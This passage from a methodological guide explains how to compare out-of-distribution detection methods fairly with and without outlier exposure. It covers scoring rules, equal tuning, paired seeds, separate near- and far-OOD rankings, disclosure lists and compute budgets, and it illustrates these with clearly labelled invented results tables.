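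The baselines also need good scoring rules. Plain outlier exposure usually uses MSP, which is based only on the largest class probability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using the uniform loss itself as the score, which depends on every class probability, often works better on the same network. This reduced the average false-alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5% with Tiny ImageNet as ID data, and from 28.2% to 19.6% with Places365. A new training method with a rate of 8% on Tiny ImageNet would look like a big advance over plain outlier exposure with MSP, but changing only the baseline's scoring rule gives a slightly lower rate of 7.5%.

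Lunardi and colleagues included both baselines in their study of time series. The table shows the share of near-OOD outliers in the UEA archive that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID data.

| Training | Scoring rule | Missed outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | MSP | 76.1 |
| ID-versus-outlier classifier | Mahalanobis++ | 13.3 |
| HyperTF without outliers | Mahalanobis++ | 6.1 |
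| HyperTF with outliers | Mahalanobis++ | 4.9 |
| HyperTF with outliers | MSP | 84.6 |

HyperTF appears to beat plain outlier exposure by 71 points when scored with Mahalanobis++, but it does worse than plain outlier exposure when scored with MSP. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from the scoring rule. A fair comparison would also apply Mahalanobis++ to the network trained with plain outlier exposure.

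The comparison with the simple classifier is more informative because HyperTF and the classifier both use Mahalanobis++. HyperTF missed far fewer outliers even when it trained on none, so its advantage comes mainly from how it trains on ID data. Lunardi and colleagues also replaced the original Mahalanobis score in SSD+, an older method, with Mahalanobis++, which consistently improved SSD+'s results.

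### Equal tuning

If researchers try 50 settings for their own method and one for each rival, their method will probably look better than it is. Each method should get the same number of trials, and the paper should report that number. A method with no settings to tune, such as plain MSP, needs no trials.

Some methods need many trials to work at all. In the plant disease experiments of *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the first attempt to train WOODS reduced validation accuracy by 20%. Stable training required a learning rate 100 times smaller for one part of the method, a looser limit on false alarms and a cap on a penalty that otherwise kept growing. With a strict limit on trials, WOODS might have looked useless. But this tuning is part of the work of using the method, and readers should know about it.

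Researchers should choose every method's settings on the same validation outliers, which must be separate from both the auxiliary and the test outliers. Using different images from the same source is not always enough. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O for training and another 400 for validation, so the chosen settings may favour methods that are good at recognizing ImageNet-O in particular. Validation outliers from another source would avoid this.

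Validation outliers are a problem for the unexposed condition too, because a method tuned on real ones has used outlier information. One solution is to make artificial outliers from ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by averaging pairs of photographs pixel by pixel, inverting colours and shifting the colour channels, among other changes. Researchers who prefer real validation outliers can use them if they label the result "trained without outliers, tuned with outliers".

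When a method is sensitive to its settings, its best score is a poor guide to the performance users will get. Wang and colleagues found that the best cap for ReAct differed between test sets, so for one comparison of scoring rules they averaged each sensitive method's results over five settings, which better reflects typical performance.

### Repeated runs and paired differences

Scores vary between networks trained with different random seeds, sometimes by a lot. In OpenOOD v1.5, OpenGAN averaged 54.6% AUROC on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. A single run could easily have made it look respectable or far worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 50%.

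Reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs is established practice. A recommended addition is to pair the runs. For each seed, researchers train one classifier and fine-tune two copies of it, one with outliers and one without. They then calculate the difference for each pair, as in this invented example:

| Seed | Without outliers | With outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
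| 1 | 88.0 | 90.1 | +2.1 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 91.4 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 87.2 | 89.5 | +2.3 |
| 4 | 90.1 | 91.9 | +1.8 |
| 5 | 88.7 | 90.6 | +1.9 |
| Mean | 88.7 | 90.7 | +2.0 |

The scores in each column vary by about a point, mostly because some classifiers start out better than others. The differences within pairs vary much less because both copies in a pair start from the same classifier. A 95% confidence interval based on the pairs runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the columns as ten unrelated networks, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 3.6 points.

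Researchers can estimate interactions the same way, by calculating the interaction for each seed and averaging the results. Different test sets don't count as repeated runs, because scoring one network on six test sets doesn't show how a second network would perform.

### Methods that cannot run under both conditions

Most post-hoc rules can run on an exposed network even if their developers never tried it, so a method that does not use outliers usually could. Some training methods, including NPOS and the related method CIDER, are exceptions. The uniform loss needs class probabilities, and these methods train a network without the final layer that would produce them. A different loss might let such a method learn from outliers, as HyperTF's contrastive loss does, but the result would be a new variant that needs its own name.

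A method that can't use outliers belongs in the unexposed ranking, with a dash in the exposed one. It can still be compared with exposed detectors when choosing a complete system to deploy.

Other methods can't work without outliers. Examples are a reject class trained on web photographs and RecOE, whose score requires a subspace learned from outliers. These methods get a dash in the unexposed ranking. Their main baselines are plain outlier exposure and the ID-versus-outlier classifier, both trained on the same outliers. The table should also include a strong unexposed detector, because a method that needs outliers is hard to justify if it performs worse than one that doesn't.

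Researchers should explain any missing results, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a method failed, was impossible to run or needed too much computing power. Zhang and colleagues explain theirs, noting for example that they didn't have enough computing power to run CSI, VOS and NPOS on ImageNet.

### Unknown pretraining data

If a model's pretraining data is unknown, researchers can't tell whether the test classes are new to it. They can still measure the effect of outlier exposure by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with exposure and one without. Because both copies share the same pretraining, any difference between them comes from later training. The gain may be smaller than for a network trained from scratch, since a model that already recognizes the test classes has less to learn.

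Comparisons between models are harder. When Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2 against an ordinary classifier, they chose versions with the same basic architecture. This removes one possible explanation for any difference in results, but the pretraining data still differ. A paper should therefore rank such models separately and enter "unknown" for the overlap between their pretraining data and the test classes, because a blank entry might suggest that there is none.

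The auxiliary outliers can also overlap with the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP using 15 million Flickr photographs as outliers, all of which were also in CLIP's pretraining data. They found no clear relation between detection performance and the distance from auxiliary to test outliers. They suspect that training CLIP to classify these photographs as outliers damaged its features.

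### Separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD data

An overall average can depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised AUROC by 1.50 points over MSP on near-OOD data and lowered it by 1.11 on far-OOD data. Exposure is ahead by 0.2 points if the two groups count equally, but MSP is ahead by 0.07 if each of the two near-OOD and three far-OOD test sets counts equally. Both margins are tiny, and neither shows that exposure helped with one group and hurt with the other.

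Separate results also show readers where similarity between auxiliary and test outliers may have helped. Readers can give more weight to the group of test outliers most like those they expect in their system.

Each condition and group should have its own ranking. Ranks make reversals easy to see, but they exaggerate small differences. For example, on the exposed CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues, the second-best and sixth-best scoring rules differed by less than 0.1 points. Methods should share a rank when the confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

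### A model results table

The invented results below illustrate how to report a fair comparison. The proposed detectors are a new scoring rule, which works on any classifier, and a new training method, which requires outliers. All classifiers in the "None" rows had the same extra fine-tuning as those exposed to outliers. Numbers in brackets are ranks within each condition, and an equals sign marks a tie.

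| Auxiliary outliers | Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MSP | 82.0 (2) | 90.8 (1=) | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| None | New rule | 84.1 (1) | 91.0 (1=) | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| None | New training method | – | – | – | – |
| Set 1 | MSP (plain outlier exposure) | 87.5 (2) | 95.0 (1=) | 94.5 | 70.2 |
| Set 1 | New rule | 86.0 (3) | 93.1 (4) | 94.5 | 70.2 |
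| Set 1 | New training method | 88.9 (1) | 94.8 (1=) | 93.6 | 69.1 |
| Set 1 | ID-versus-outlier classifier | 79.8 (4) | 95.1 (1=) | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| Set 2 | MSP (plain outlier exposure) | 84.6 (1=) | 93.9 (1=) | 94.6 | 71.5 |
| Set 2 | New rule | 84.4 (1=) | 93.0 (4) | 94.6 | 71.5 |
| Set 2 | New training method | 84.7 (1=) | 94.1 (1=) | 93.9 | 70.4 |
| Set 2 | ID-versus-outlier classifier | 76.5 (4) | 94.0 (1=) | 94.8 | 74.0 |

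MSP and the new rule have the same accuracy in each condition because they share a network. The ID-versus-outlier classifier is a separate network, so it doesn't change the original classifier's accuracy.

A second, smaller table gives the paired differences between the new rule and MSP, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval after each.

| New rule minus MSP | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
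| Without outliers | +2.1 ± 0.4 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| With set 1 | −1.5 ± 0.3 | −1.9 ± 0.4 |
| With set 2 | −0.2 ± 0.4 | −0.9 ± 0.3 |
| Interaction, set 1 | −3.6 ± 0.5 | −2.1 ± 0.6 |
| Interaction, set 2 | −2.3 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.5 |

On these numbers, the new rule is useful for people who have no outliers and want to catch near-OOD inputs. With outliers, MSP is as good or better. The new training method leads on near-OOD data with set 1 but not with set 2, and it lowers accuracy with both.

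### What to disclose

Most of the following fits in one paragraph or a short table in an appendix:

- **Source:** the name and version of the auxiliary collection, and whether the ID or test data come from the same source.
- **Size:** how many outliers were available and how many the network actually saw. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of their 80 million pictures.
- **Filtering:** what the researchers removed, and how. Wang and colleagues, for example, took out pictures belonging to classes in CIFAR, Places or LSUN.
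- **Remaining overlap:** any images, classes, sources or close features that the auxiliary outliers still share with the test outliers, and any known classes left among the auxiliary data.
- **Tuning:** the validation outliers, the number of settings tried for each method, and whether the same data also decided when to stop training.
- **Pretraining:** the starting model, its training data, and whether these include the test classes ("yes", "no" or "unknown").
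- **ID accuracy:** classification accuracy with and without exposure, from the same runs as the detection scores.
- **Accuracy under covariate shift:** accuracy on altered images of known classes, with the type and strength of the changes.

The accuracy figures can change how readers judge a method. When Lunardi and colleagues added outliers to HyperTF's training on the UCR archive, the share of near-OOD outliers it missed fell only from 12.9% to 12.6%, while its F1 score for ordinary classification, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.5% to 79.1%. Many users would reject that trade, and they can see it because the paper reports both figures in the same row.

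For covariate shift, researchers can use existing test images. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-C, spread over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

### What it costs

For post-hoc scoring rules, running everything twice doesn't double the compute, because all the rules can score the same pair of networks. Ten rules need only two networks per seed rather than twenty. Some of the comparisons missing from published work would have required no further training. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, for example, scoring the networks from outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning with both MSP and energy would have helped to separate the effect of the rule from that of the training.

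Fine-tuning also keeps compute low. Suppose a classifier trains for 100 epochs and its exposed copy trains for ten more, with two outliers for every ID image. Each exposed epoch takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary one, so the exposed detector takes the equivalent of 130 ordinary epochs. The control copy, fine-tuned without outliers, adds ten more, or about 8%.

For methods that train from scratch, the second condition takes substantial extra compute, and a second auxiliary set takes more. Researchers can reduce the compute most by testing fewer datasets and architectures. A complete comparison on one ID dataset is more informative than four comparisons that mix exposed and unexposed methods.

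A minimum version for a small budget could look like this:

1. Train a classifier on one ID dataset with three random seeds.
2. Fine-tune two copies of each classifier for the same number of epochs, one with outliers and one without. About 50,000 varied outliers may be enough, since Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no loss with that number.
3. Choose settings on artificial outliers made from ID images, with the same number of trials for each method.
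4. Score both copies with MSP and the new rule on one near-OOD and one far-OOD test set, after removing shared classes.
5. Report all the paired differences, the accuracy of both copies and the disclosure list. With only three seeds, a confidence interval will be wide, so it is better to print the three differences themselves.

This can be done on modest hardware. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* trained all its plant disease detectors on a single Apple M2 chip. Fine-tuning may also be safer for small datasets, because training with outlier exposure from scratch did not converge reliably in that study, which used about 10,000 images.

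Researchers who can't afford even this version can compare all the methods under one condition, provided that they claim nothing about the other.
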